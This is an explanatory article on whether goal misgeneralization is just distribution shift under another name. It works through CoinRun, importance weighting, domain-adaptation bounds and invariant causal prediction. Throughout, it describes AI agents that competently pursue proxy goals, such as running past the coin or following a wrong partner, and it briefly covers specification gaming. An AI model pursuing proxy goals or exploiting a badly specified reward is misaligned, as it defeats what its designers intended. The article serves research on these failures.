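# Goal misgeneralization and the older research on distribution shift

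## Distribution shift and goal misgeneralization explained

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. AI safety researchers introduced the name in 2022. Distribution shift, also known as dataset shift, is an older and much broader subject that covers every difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. Goal misgeneralization appears only when a system leaves the conditions of its training, so it falls under distribution shift by definition, and critics have asked what the new name adds. Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, since researchers on distribution shift talk about probability distributions over inputs and outputs, while AI safety researchers talk about agents and their goals, and the two groups can describe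 the same event quite differently.

### Training data and the data met in use

The plainest setting is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that already carry the right answer. Write X for the input, say an email, and Y for the output or label, say "spam" or "not spam". The theory supposes that all the training examples come independently from one joint distribution p(x, y), which fixes how often each pairing of email and label turns up. The learner wants a function f whose predictions have a small average error over that whole distribution. Nobody has the distribution itself, so the learner settles for the average over the n examples in hand:

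(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Choosing the f with the lowest average loss is called empirical risk minimization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used it as the baseline for more elaborate methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. To check the result, engineers hold back some examples and test f on them. This check works as long as the data f is later used on also come from p. Distribution shift means that they come from a different distribution q.

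The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y equals p(x) p(y | x), the frequency of each input times the probability of each label given that input. It also equals p(y) p(x | y), the frequency of each label times the probability of each input given that label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) describes each kind as the replacement of one factor by another.

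In covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input) the inputs change and the correct output for each input does not:

p(x) p(y | x) → q(x) p(y | x)

A shift of this kind occurs when a car's camera system is trained to spot pedestrians by day and then used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same.

In label shift, or prior probability shift, the labels become more or less common while each label goes on producing the same sort of input:

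p(y) p(x | y) → q(y) p(x | y)

A diagnostic program trained in summer may be used during a flu epidemic. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that this is the right model for medicine because diseases cause symptoms, so the probability that a flu patient has a fever can be expected to stay the same. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu changes with how common flu is. If 80% of flu patients and 10% of all other patients have a fever, then a fever means flu about 7% of the time when one patient in a hundred has flu, and 67% of the time when one in five does. A program that still uses the summer figure during the epidemic will miss most of the cases.

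Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label:

p(x) p(y | x) → p(x) q(y | x)

One person may mark as junk a newsletter that another person enjoys, so a spam filter moved from the first inbox to the second can encounter the same message with the opposite label. In the extreme case described in the 2021 work on language processing, every answer in a yes-or-no task is flipped, so the two tasks contradict each other even though only the distribution has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs.

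Most of this was textbook material long before anyone wrote about misgeneralized goals. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others (2009), opens with a chapter by Amos Storkey that has sections on covariate shift, prior probability shift and sample selection bias. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) followed three years later. The distinctions between the kinds of shift are still a little unclear. If each input has exactly one correct label, covariate shift and label shift can hold at once. It is also meaningless to compare p(y | x) with q(y | x) at an input that occurs in only one of the two datasets. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a definition meant to avoid ill-defined cases in the existing theory. It pairs inputs from the old data with inputs from the new by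 optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, and then compares the labels in each pair.

How an engineer can prepare for a distribution shift depends on how much is known about it in advance. Suppose a model has learned to read medical scans from three hospitals. If a fourth hospital provides its own scans, even without diagnoses, the engineer can adjust the model to them before it is used there. This is domain adaptation. If the model has to work at hospitals that haven't been identified yet, no such scans are available, and the problem is domain generalization. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet et al., 2013) also distinguishes the two by whether the target domain is observed during training. The same passage treats "covariate shift" as another name for domain adaptation, which suggests how loosely these terms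 are used. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) still uses this distinction between adaptation and generalization.

Domain generalization uses no data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that it therefore has to assume some statistical regularity holds across both the training domains and the unseen one, and build the predictor only on that regularity. Different algorithms assume different regularities. Causality researchers study the same set-up under the name "learning from multiple environments", where an environment is a data source or setting with its own distribution.

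### Reinforcement learning and the game CoinRun

Most work on goal misgeneralization concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards rather than from a list of right answers. In each state, the agent chooses an action and receives a number, called the reward, along with a new state. Its policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. A simple example is the maze that Brown and Young (2026) built for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sees a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives −0.1. An agent that reaches the goal in ten moves finishes with a total of 0.1, and one that wanders for the full 200 steps finishes with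 −20.

Distribution shift extends easily to reinforcement learning. Either the agent's observations change or the environment starts responding differently to its actions, and the agent has to keep earning high reward despite the change.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed at OpenAI for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because researchers were routinely testing agents on the same levels they had trained on. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and its only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie in between, and touching one kills the character. A computer generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply is practically unlimited, and Cobbe and colleagues could test agents on levels they had not trained on. However,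 the training and test levels came from the same distribution, so the coin was at the far right in all of them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The reward was still 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the agents got no practice on the altered levels. They still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

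This could happen because getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same behavior and earned the same reward on every training level. An agent could have learned either goal and received the same training score. The researchers preferred one of the two, but nothing in the training levels indicated which.

### What counts as a misgeneralized goal

Langosco and colleagues' definition closely follows the example. Designers train an agent on a reward R, and then some aspect of its environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls R the intended goal and R′ a proxy goal, which encourages similar behavior in training but different behavior afterwards.

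The words "appears to" limit that definition to the agent's behavior, so an agent can meet it whether or not its network contains anything like a stored goal. Several descriptions may fit the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, not simply to the right, and ran further experiments to tell the two apart. The definition only requires that some plausible proxy account for the behavior.

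*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of goal misgeneralization that arose unplanned in other work at DeepMind. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and during training it shared its world with an expert that already did so. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner too, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. The same team showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, so the model had to get their values from the user before answering. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still generated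 a question for the user, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

Two other failures can be mistaken for goal misgeneralization. In a capability generalization failure, the agent loses its competence. In CoinRun, it gets stuck or dies on an obstacle, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this in a presentation by altering the contrast of the image that the agent receives. The game is the same, but the agent can no longer make sense of what it sees. This failure also produces a low score, so someone has to look at the agent's behavior to distinguish it from goal misgeneralization.

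The other related problem is a badly specified reward, where the designers reward the wrong behavior. Suppose they had rewarded the CoinRun agent for every step to the right. The agent would then score well by running past the coin. Shah and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for exploiting a poorly chosen reward. In this case the score does distinguish the two problems, because an agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

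That test assumes that the reward has a definite value in situations that never came up in training. In CoinRun it does, because the game rewards reaching the coin wherever it is. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is less clear-cut. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Going to the gem is a mistake only if the designers had the shape in mind and not the color, and the training reward didn't distinguish between the two. Richard Ngo raises this problem in his February 2026 essay *the ml ontology and the alignment ontology*. He regards "goal misgeneralization" as an attempt to fit an idea from safety research into the terms of mainstream machine learning, and thinks it confused people because "correct generalization" is not a well-defined concept. Brown and Young keep the term but place it within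 the broader question of what an agent with a given training history will pursue in an environment it has never seen, which they call goal generalisation. That question has an answer even if no one has decided which behavior would be correct.

### Three claims in the dispute

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the argument suggests. Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a type of out-of-distribution generalization failure in the first sentence of their abstract. The critics can accept that the agent ran past the coin. They object to the suggestion that this was a new finding, and their objection usually combines three separate claims.

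One view is that goal misgeneralization is an old phenomenon. Specialists in distribution shift had long known that models rely on spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the target that hold in training but can fail in use. For example, an image classifier may rely on the background behind an object. Specialists also used the term underspecification for cases where many different models fit the available data equally well. Whether an agent that runs to the wrong place is another example of these problems, or has some property the classifier lacks, is a conceptual question that can be settled much of the way by comparing the definitions carefully.

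Even if the phenomenon is as old as the critics say, the older methods may not solve it. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested domain generalization algorithms on seven image datasets, carefully tuned empirical risk minimization did as well as the specialized methods. Langosco and colleagues suggested that methods from that literature might help, but only experiments on agents can show whether they do.

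The remaining complaint is that safety researchers failed to cite the older work. Readers can check this in the reference list of each paper, and the answer may differ between a peer-reviewed article and an early web forum post. The complaint is relevant to who deserves credit and whether people wasted effort rediscovering known results, but not to whether the older methods would have made the agent stop for the coin.

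## The view that goal misgeneralization is dataset shift under another name

The claim that safety researchers rediscovered dataset shift and gave it a new name appears mainly in informal remarks, and hardly anyone has put it so bluntly in print. Machine learning academics have published a milder version, briefly citing the CoinRun result as another case of a problem their field had already named.

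### Who makes the charge

They usually mean shortcut learning, which covers any model that scores well by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from Pong, a video game in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. The game keeps the opposing paddle level with the ball, so an agent can learn to position its paddle by watching its opponent's and ignore the ball. The paper first calls this "goal misalignment", in much the same sense as goal misgeneralization, and a few sentences later calls it shortcut learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) treats misalignment and shortcut learning under a single heading. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) is more explicit. It notes that machine learning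 systems tend to exploit spurious correlations, adds that this is "no different in RL settings", and cites Langosco and colleagues in support.

These passages assume that the two problems are the same without arguing for it. Pong also isn't an ideal test case. The CoinRun agent at least reaches the end of the level, but if the opposing paddle in Pong stops following the ball, the agent misses, and it's not obvious that it is competently pursuing some other goal.

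Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI for several years, came close to this view. In the newsletter post *What is inner alignment?*, Leike called an early version of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment the best empirical example of the problem so far. But Leike doubted that such failures "would be very surprising to people who have worked on meta-RL", the branch of reinforcement learning that trains agents on many tasks so that they learn new ones quickly. Leike thought the most important milestone would be a failure that did surprise machine learning practitioners.

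Stephen Casper's essay *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* uses the words "reinvented" and "renamed", but about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. His main example is the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Safety researchers adopted them for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, while other deep learning researchers had been studying much the same problem as "entanglement" since at least 2012. Casper thought the separate vocabulary had cut the two groups off from each other's results. One commenter saw the same pattern in safety work on learning human values, and another defended reframing old ideas as useful in itself. The same complaint could easily be made about goal misgeneralization, but it would need separate evidence.

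A commenter on Richard Ngo's *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* counted "training-serving skew" in commercial AI systems as a weak form of goal misgeneralization. Engineers use that phrase for a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The commenter meant this as encouragement, since it would let researchers study the problem in existing systems, but a critic could just as well conclude that the problem already had a name.

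Safety researchers have conceded much of this view. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls the failure a strict subset of generalization failures, and *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) presents it as a particularly severe risk of distribution shift. A forum post, *Explaining inner alignment to myself*, equates inner misalignment with "poor generalization of goal learning" and analyzes it using statistical learning theory. The concern is also older than the name. The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described most machine learning systems as resting on an "extremely brittle implicit contract" under which they are sure to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical.

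Goal misgeneralization can be a subset of dataset shift, however, without being the same thing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) attributes goal misgeneralization to distributional shift, which it notes researchers have documented very widely. It still found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak at the time, partly because nobody could show conclusively that the systems in the examples had learned a goal at all. If the two terms meant the same thing, the evidence for distributional shift would also have been evidence for goal misgeneralization.

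### When every failure counts as distribution shift

In its loosest form, this view is too broad, because it makes every catastrophe a case of distribution shift. Developers hope to release only systems that behaved acceptably in training, so if a released system causes a disaster, something about its situation has presumably changed. Safety researchers have raised this objection on their own forums, against colleagues who describe the main danger as distribution shift. They add that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the label doesn't narrow anything down. One of them offered a deliberately unfair analogy. Most dangerous human behavior now happens outside the region where humans evolved, so one could accurately attribute it to "locational shift" without explaining anything.

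The loose definition does exclude two kinds of failure. In one, a system misbehaved in training and nobody noticed, which is a failure of evaluation. In the other, several systems cause harm together while each behaves just as it did in training. But a definition that excludes only these cases can't show that goal misgeneralization is a rediscovery, because it would make nearly every other failure a rediscovery too.

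A critic therefore needs to make the narrower claim that goal misgeneralization fits one of the defined kinds of dataset shift and that the existing theory of that kind applies to it. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) complain that earlier work connected the two fields only by informal analogy. They instead match definitions from one field to definitions from the other, for problems they group under security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy. They match covariate shift with data pruning, which selects a smaller training set that works about as well as the full one. CoinRun also fits the definition of covariate shift.

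### CoinRun as covariate shift

Let x be the state of a CoinRun level, including the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin, and let y be the best action in that state. Only the mix of levels changes between training and test. The reward and the physics of the game stay the same, so the best action in any given state does too. If the coin is on a ledge halfway along the level, the character should go to the ledge, and this would also have been true during training if such a level had come up.

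The altered game is therefore a case of covariate shift, which specialists regard as one of the milder kinds of shift because everything the model correctly learned is still true. Leike's toy example of inner misalignment has the same form. An agent chooses among slot machines that display a list of numbers, o, instead of paying out. The hidden reward is a fixed function of those numbers, r = f(o), and the agent has to learn f from feedback in training. At test time f is unchanged, but the machines display different kinds of numbers. The agent's version of f may be badly wrong for these, in which case the agent optimizes the wrong reward.

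CoinRun has two complications. First, the agent sees only the part of the level around its character, so if it jumps over the coin and runs on, the coin disappears from view. The best action then depends on what the agent saw earlier, and for the same screen it can differ between training and the test. Second, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches, whereas a spam filter's outputs don't affect which emails it receives. Both complications go away if x stands for a whole level and the loss measures how badly the agent does on it. The generator produces levels independently of the agent, so p and q are then ordinary fixed distributions.

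### Importance weighting

The standard remedy for covariate shift comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The designers want a small average loss under q, but their examples come from p. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns one average into the other:

Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · ℓ(x)

Under covariate shift, researchers can train on the examples they have if they multiply the loss on each one by the importance weight q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the input's probability in training and q(x) is its probability in use. The loss on an input that is three times as common in use as in training is therefore multiplied by three. Liu and colleagues give the formula with the joint probabilities of inputs and labels, which reduces to q(x)/p(x) here because p(y | x) appears in both numerator and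 denominator and cancels.

Suppose there are 100,000 training levels, and 2% of them have the coin at a random spot while the rest have it at the right-hand end. In the test, every level has a random coin. (A few random coins will land at the end by chance, which the calculation ignores.) Random-coin levels make up 0.02 of the training distribution and all of the test distribution, so each gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The other 98,000 levels get a weight of zero. The total weight is still 100,000, but it now rests on 2,000 levels. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

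(2,000 × 50)² / (2,000 × 50²) = 2,000

The designers have 100,000 levels but can estimate test performance only about as precisely as if they had 2,000. That may well be enough, since Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels reduced the failure considerably even without weighting.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the same situation in general terms. A share α of the training levels can distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and in use that share rises to β. The weights are then β/α for the distinguishing levels and (1 − β)/(1 − α) for the rest. If α is 2% and half the levels in use have random coins, the weights are 25 and about 0.51, and the effective sample size is about 7,800. Ordinary training can neglect the distinguishing levels because they contribute so little to average reward. With the same α, an agent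 that collected every coin at the right-hand end and missed every random one would lose only 0.2 points of average reward out of 10 in training, but it would get no reward in a test made up entirely of random coins.

In Shimodaira's analysis, though, weighting helps most when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve and has to choose where the line should fit best. A model that can represent the true relation doesn't face this trade-off, and unweighted training finds the right answer given enough data. A large neural network is closer to the second case. It can represent "go to the coin", and once it makes no errors on any of the 100,000 levels, the loss is zero however the levels are weighted.

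That reassurance depends on the data including cases that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Such cases become rarer as α shrinks. When α is 0.1%, each has a weight of 1,000 and the effective sample size is 100. At 0.001%, a single level carries the whole weight of 100,000. In Langosco and colleagues' main experiment α was zero, so the training set contained no random-coin levels to reweight, and the weight itself, 1/0, is undefined.

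### Test cases absent from training

Importance weighting requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is, a condition that statisticians call overlap or common support. The training set doesn't have to contain every test level, as long as the training distribution could have produced it. Cobbe and colleagues' test levels met this condition because the generator that made the training levels could also have made them, even though they were new to the agents. A level with the coin halfway along did not meet it in Langosco and colleagues' main training runs, which could never have produced one.

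More cautious methods can run into the same limit. In distributionally robust optimization, engineers who don't know q choose a set of candidate distributions and train the model to keep its loss low on the worst of them. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) derives guarantees for a setting of this type, in which the test distribution is always a reweighting of the training distribution. Reweighting levels that all have the coin at the end can't produce a level with the coin anywhere else. Engineers could add random-coin levels to the set of candidates by hand, but they would first have to think of them.

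The case for calling this covariate shift is also weaker because training included no such levels. Covariate shift requires the correct output for each input to stay the same, but training data can't show the correct output for an input that never occurs in it. In CoinRun, the rules of the game determine the correct output. Nothing determined it in the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, so a critic can call that experiment covariate shift only after deciding which object was the right one.

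Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle has the same structure. He defined "grue" as the color of things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adapts the puzzle to AI safety by defining "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in use. Developers who train a system on safe responses have also trained it on saferous ones. In CoinRun, E could be "the coin is at the right-hand end". The training levels would then fit three rules equally well: "go to the coin", "go to the coin while E holds, otherwise go to the end", and "go to the coin while E holds, otherwise stand still".

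People don't take grue seriously as a hypothesis about emeralds, and learning algorithms also favor some rules over others. The same paper proposes comparing an algorithm with an idealized universal predictor to find out whether a given mistake is caused by the algorithm. If the ideal predictor avoids the mistake on the same data, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If it makes the same mistake, researchers should work out what extra information led them to expect something else, and give that information to the learner. In CoinRun, the ideal predictor could easily make the same mistake. A person who had seen thousands of levels end at the same wall, and had never heard that the coin mattered, might also run to the wall. Leike thought it unreasonable to expect the maze agent to know which way to generalize, but considered this beside the point because, in Leike's view,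 the danger is a system that competently optimizes for the wrong goal.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Domain adaptation has a theory that still gives an answer when the weights are undefined. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a target domain T after learning from a source domain S. For yes-or-no predictions, every model h in a class H satisfies

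ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the model's error rate in the target domain, T. The first term on the right is its error rate in the source domain, S, which engineers can measure. The second term, ½ d, measures the divergence between the two domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error across both domains that any single model in H achieves. If λ is large, no model in H does well in both domains, and there is little point in adapting.

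The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. Whenever h is wrong in the target domain, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most ½ d. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement in the source domain is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

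We can apply the bound to CoinRun by treating each level as a yes-or-no question about whether the right-hand end is the place to go. A coin-seeking model outputs yes only when the coin is there, while an end-seeking model always outputs yes. With no randomly placed coins in training, both models have a source error of zero and their outputs are always the same. In the test their outputs differ on every level, so ½ d takes its largest possible value, 1. The coin-seeking model is right in both domains, so λ is zero. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which means that the target error is at most 100%, as it is for any model. The bound is the same for both models, although the coin-seeking model makes no errors in the test and the end-seeking model is wrong on every level.

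The bound hardly improves if 2% of the training levels have randomly placed coins, because the gap in disagreement only falls from 1 to 0.98. The end-seeking model now has a source error of 0.02 and a bound of 1, while the coin-seeking model has a source error of zero and a bound of 0.98. Importance weighting makes much better use of the same levels. It multiplies the errors on them by 50, which correctly gives an estimated test error of 100% for the end-seeking model and zero for the coin-seeking model.

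Engineers sometimes try to lower the divergence by training a network to represent both domains in the same way. In CoinRun, the representation would have to omit whether the coin is at the end. The divergence would then drop to zero, but any model without that information must give the same answer in both domains and be wrong in one of them. λ would therefore rise to 1, and the total would not change.

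A critic can get more out of the theory by applying it separately to two parts of the task, getting past obstacles and choosing a destination. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and left the obstacles alone, so the distribution of obstacles was essentially the same in training and in the test. For models that only decide how to get past an obstacle, the divergence is close to zero, and the bound predicts that they will do about as well in the test as in training. For the choice of destination, the divergence is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Together these results come close to describing goal misgeneralization, in which skills carry over but the goal may not, and they require only a theorem from 2010. This is probably the best technical argument that goal misgeneralization is dataset shift under another name. It assumes, however, that the network handles obstacles without regard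 to the coin, and that someone has already divided the task into skills and a destination, which the theorem doesn't do.

The theory also doesn't predict where the agent will go. The bound of 1 is compatible with an agent that runs to the wall, one that stops halfway and one that goes straight to the coin. Anyone who knew this theory in 2022 had good reason to expect that moving the coin might cause a failure, but Langosco and colleagues had to test the agent in the altered levels to learn that it would run past the coin to the end of the level.

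## The view that causal invariance research already states the problem

The error bound from domain adaptation has the same value for a coin-seeking model and an end-seeking one. Causality researchers have a rule that separates the two, which is that a model should predict an outcome from its causes, because the link between cause and outcome tends to survive changes that break other correlations. A critic who applies this rule to reinforcement learning would say that a proxy goal is a feature that predicts reward without causing it, and that learning the intended goal means learning what causes reward.

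Liu and colleagues define spurious correlation as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. That nearly describes a proxy goal as well. The main difference is that a proxy goal can help cause the reward, as another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows. An agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so every key lets the agent open another chest. In the test mazes, which have twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collects all the keys before it opens the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earn no reward.

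Collecting keys does cause reward, but only indirectly, through the chests. In CoinRun's training levels, the generator puts the coin at the end of the level, and the coin determines where the reward is, so the end of the level is also an indirect cause of the reward's location. The critic should therefore say that a proxy goal is not a direct cause of reward. This refinement was also available before 2022. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, warned that predictions from indirect causes may change between environments when predictions from the direct causes do not.

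### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues start with data from several environments, such as different experimental conditions. They assume that the target Y depends on some unknown set S* of the measured variables in the same way everywhere. In the linear case,

Y = γ · X_S* + ε

where the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of the variables in S*. The inputs may otherwise change in any way. The direct causes of Y meet this condition provided that nothing interferes with Y itself. The method, invariant causal prediction, looks for them in three steps:

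1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty one, fit a regression of Y on that subset in each environment.
2. Reject the subset if a statistical test shows that the coefficients or the spread of the errors differ between environments.
3. Return the variables that belong to all the subsets that remain.

Suppose that X1 has variance 1 and causes Y, which equals X1 plus noise of variance 1 and so has variance 2. Y in turn causes X2, which equals Y plus noise of variance v, where v is 0.5 in environment A and 2 in environment B. The slope of Y on X2 alone is their covariance divided by the variance of X2, or 2/(2 + v), which falls from 0.8 in A to 0.5 in B. The slope of Y on X1 alone is 1 in both. The best prediction of Y from both variables is (v·X1 + X2)/(1 + v), and its coefficients also change between environments.

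The method rejects {X2} and {X1, X2} and accepts {X1}. However, it also accepts the empty set, since Y has the same distribution in A and B. The two accepted sets have no variable in common, so the method returns nothing. To identify X1 it needs an environment where X1 changes as well. Environment C, in which X1 has variance 3 and v is 0.5, is enough:

| Variables used | A: coefficients; error variance | B: coefficients; error variance | C: coefficients; error variance | Same throughout? |
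|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none; 2 | none; 2 | none; 4 | No |
| X1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.8; 0.4 | 0.5; 1 | 0.89; 0.44 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.33 and 0.67; 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.33; 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.67; 0.33 | No |

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable the method returns belongs to S*. This is because the method returns only the variables common to all surviving sets, which must lie inside S* if S* survives its own test. The guarantee holds even when the environments are uninformative, but the method then returns few variables or none. Peters and colleagues also proved that the method finds every direct cause in a linear model with Gaussian noise if, for example, for each variable other than Y, some environment sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean.

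These results mostly assume that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes, although Peters and colleagues extend the idea to some cases where one does. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, but a game agent receives pixels, and no single pixel causes reward. Even with a suitable list, the number of subsets to search grows quickly, reaching more than a million for 20 variables.

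### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to neural networks by letting the network find its own variables. Its example is a classifier for cows and camels, trained on photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other 90% do. Engineers usually pool and shuffle such data, which discards the evidence that the background is unreliable.

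Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an image into features, and w the final layer that turns features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues choose Φ and w to minimize

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best final layer for Φ in every environment e

If Φ passes information about the background to the final layer w, the best w for one country gives the background more weight than the best w for the other, so no single w meets the condition. If Φ passes on only the animal's shape, a single w can meet it.

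Solving this directly is hard because each constraint contains another optimization problem. For a linear final layer with squared loss, one could compute the best layer for each environment and penalize its distance from w. But as Φ gives less weight to an unreliable feature, the best layer compensates with an ever larger coefficient, and the penalty jumps when the weight reaches zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore penalize the extent to which w violates the equations that define the best layer. This penalty varies smoothly and is zero for exactly the same solutions. It is also proportional to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to w, so it extends to other losses. Finally, since doubling Φ and halving w leaves the predictions unchanged, they fix w at 1 and train only Φ:

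minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in environment e. If it would, the model relies on its features too little or too much there. The constant λ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

In the numerical example, empirical risk minimization on equal amounts of data from A and B gives the pooled model 0.56·X1 + 0.44·X2. Its mean squared error is 0.41 in A and 0.70 in B, while X1 alone has an error of 1 in both, so using X2 lowers the training error. In a new environment with v = 100, the pooled model's error rises to about 20, while the error of X1 alone is still 1. The penalty reveals this problem from A and B alone, because scaling the pooled model's outputs up would reduce its error in A and scaling them down would reduce its error in B.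 Among predictions of the form a·X1 + b·X2, the derivative is zero in both environments only for X1 and for the constant prediction zero. X1 has the lower error of the two, so training with a large enough λ leads to X1.

Invariant risk minimization works here with the same two environments from which invariant causal prediction returned nothing, because it selects the most accurate stable predictor and doesn't require a variable to appear in every stable set. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because the theorem covers only linear representations, and the number of sufficiently different environments it requires grows with the number of inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a nonlinear version.

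"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests the nonlinear case on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and the others get 1. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so a model that judges by shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is also red or green. The color matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

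| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Empirical risk minimization on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network relied mainly on color and did far worse than guessing in the test. Invariant risk minimization recovered most of the accuracy possible from shape alone. The demonstration is clear, but the task was designed for the purpose. Two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later compared specialized methods with well-tuned ordinary training and found no advantage for the specialized methods.

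### Why a single training environment is not enough

In CoinRun, Y can stand for the place where the agent gets its reward, X1 for the position of the coin and X2 for the end of the level. The three coincide in every level of Langosco and colleagues' main training runs. One generator produced all the levels, so there is only one environment and no second set of coefficients to compare. Invariant causal prediction then accepts the empty set and so returns no variables, as it does with any single environment. Invariant risk minimization reduces to ordinary training, because a model with the lowest possible loss in the only environment incurs no penalty.

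Splitting the levels into groups doesn't help. Two random halves have the same distribution. Sorting the levels by length produces groups with different distributions, but the coin is at the end in all of them. Both {coin} and {end} give stable predictions, and they share no variable. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating a reinforcement learning agent's episodes as separate environments. With 100,000 training levels, that would give 100,000 environments in which running to the end works perfectly.

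A reinforcement learning agent acts on its environment rather than just observing it, so in principle it could find out what causes reward by experimenting. These levels give it little chance to do so, because the coin lies next to the final wall and touching the coin ends the episode. The agent can hardly reach the end of the level without getting the coin.

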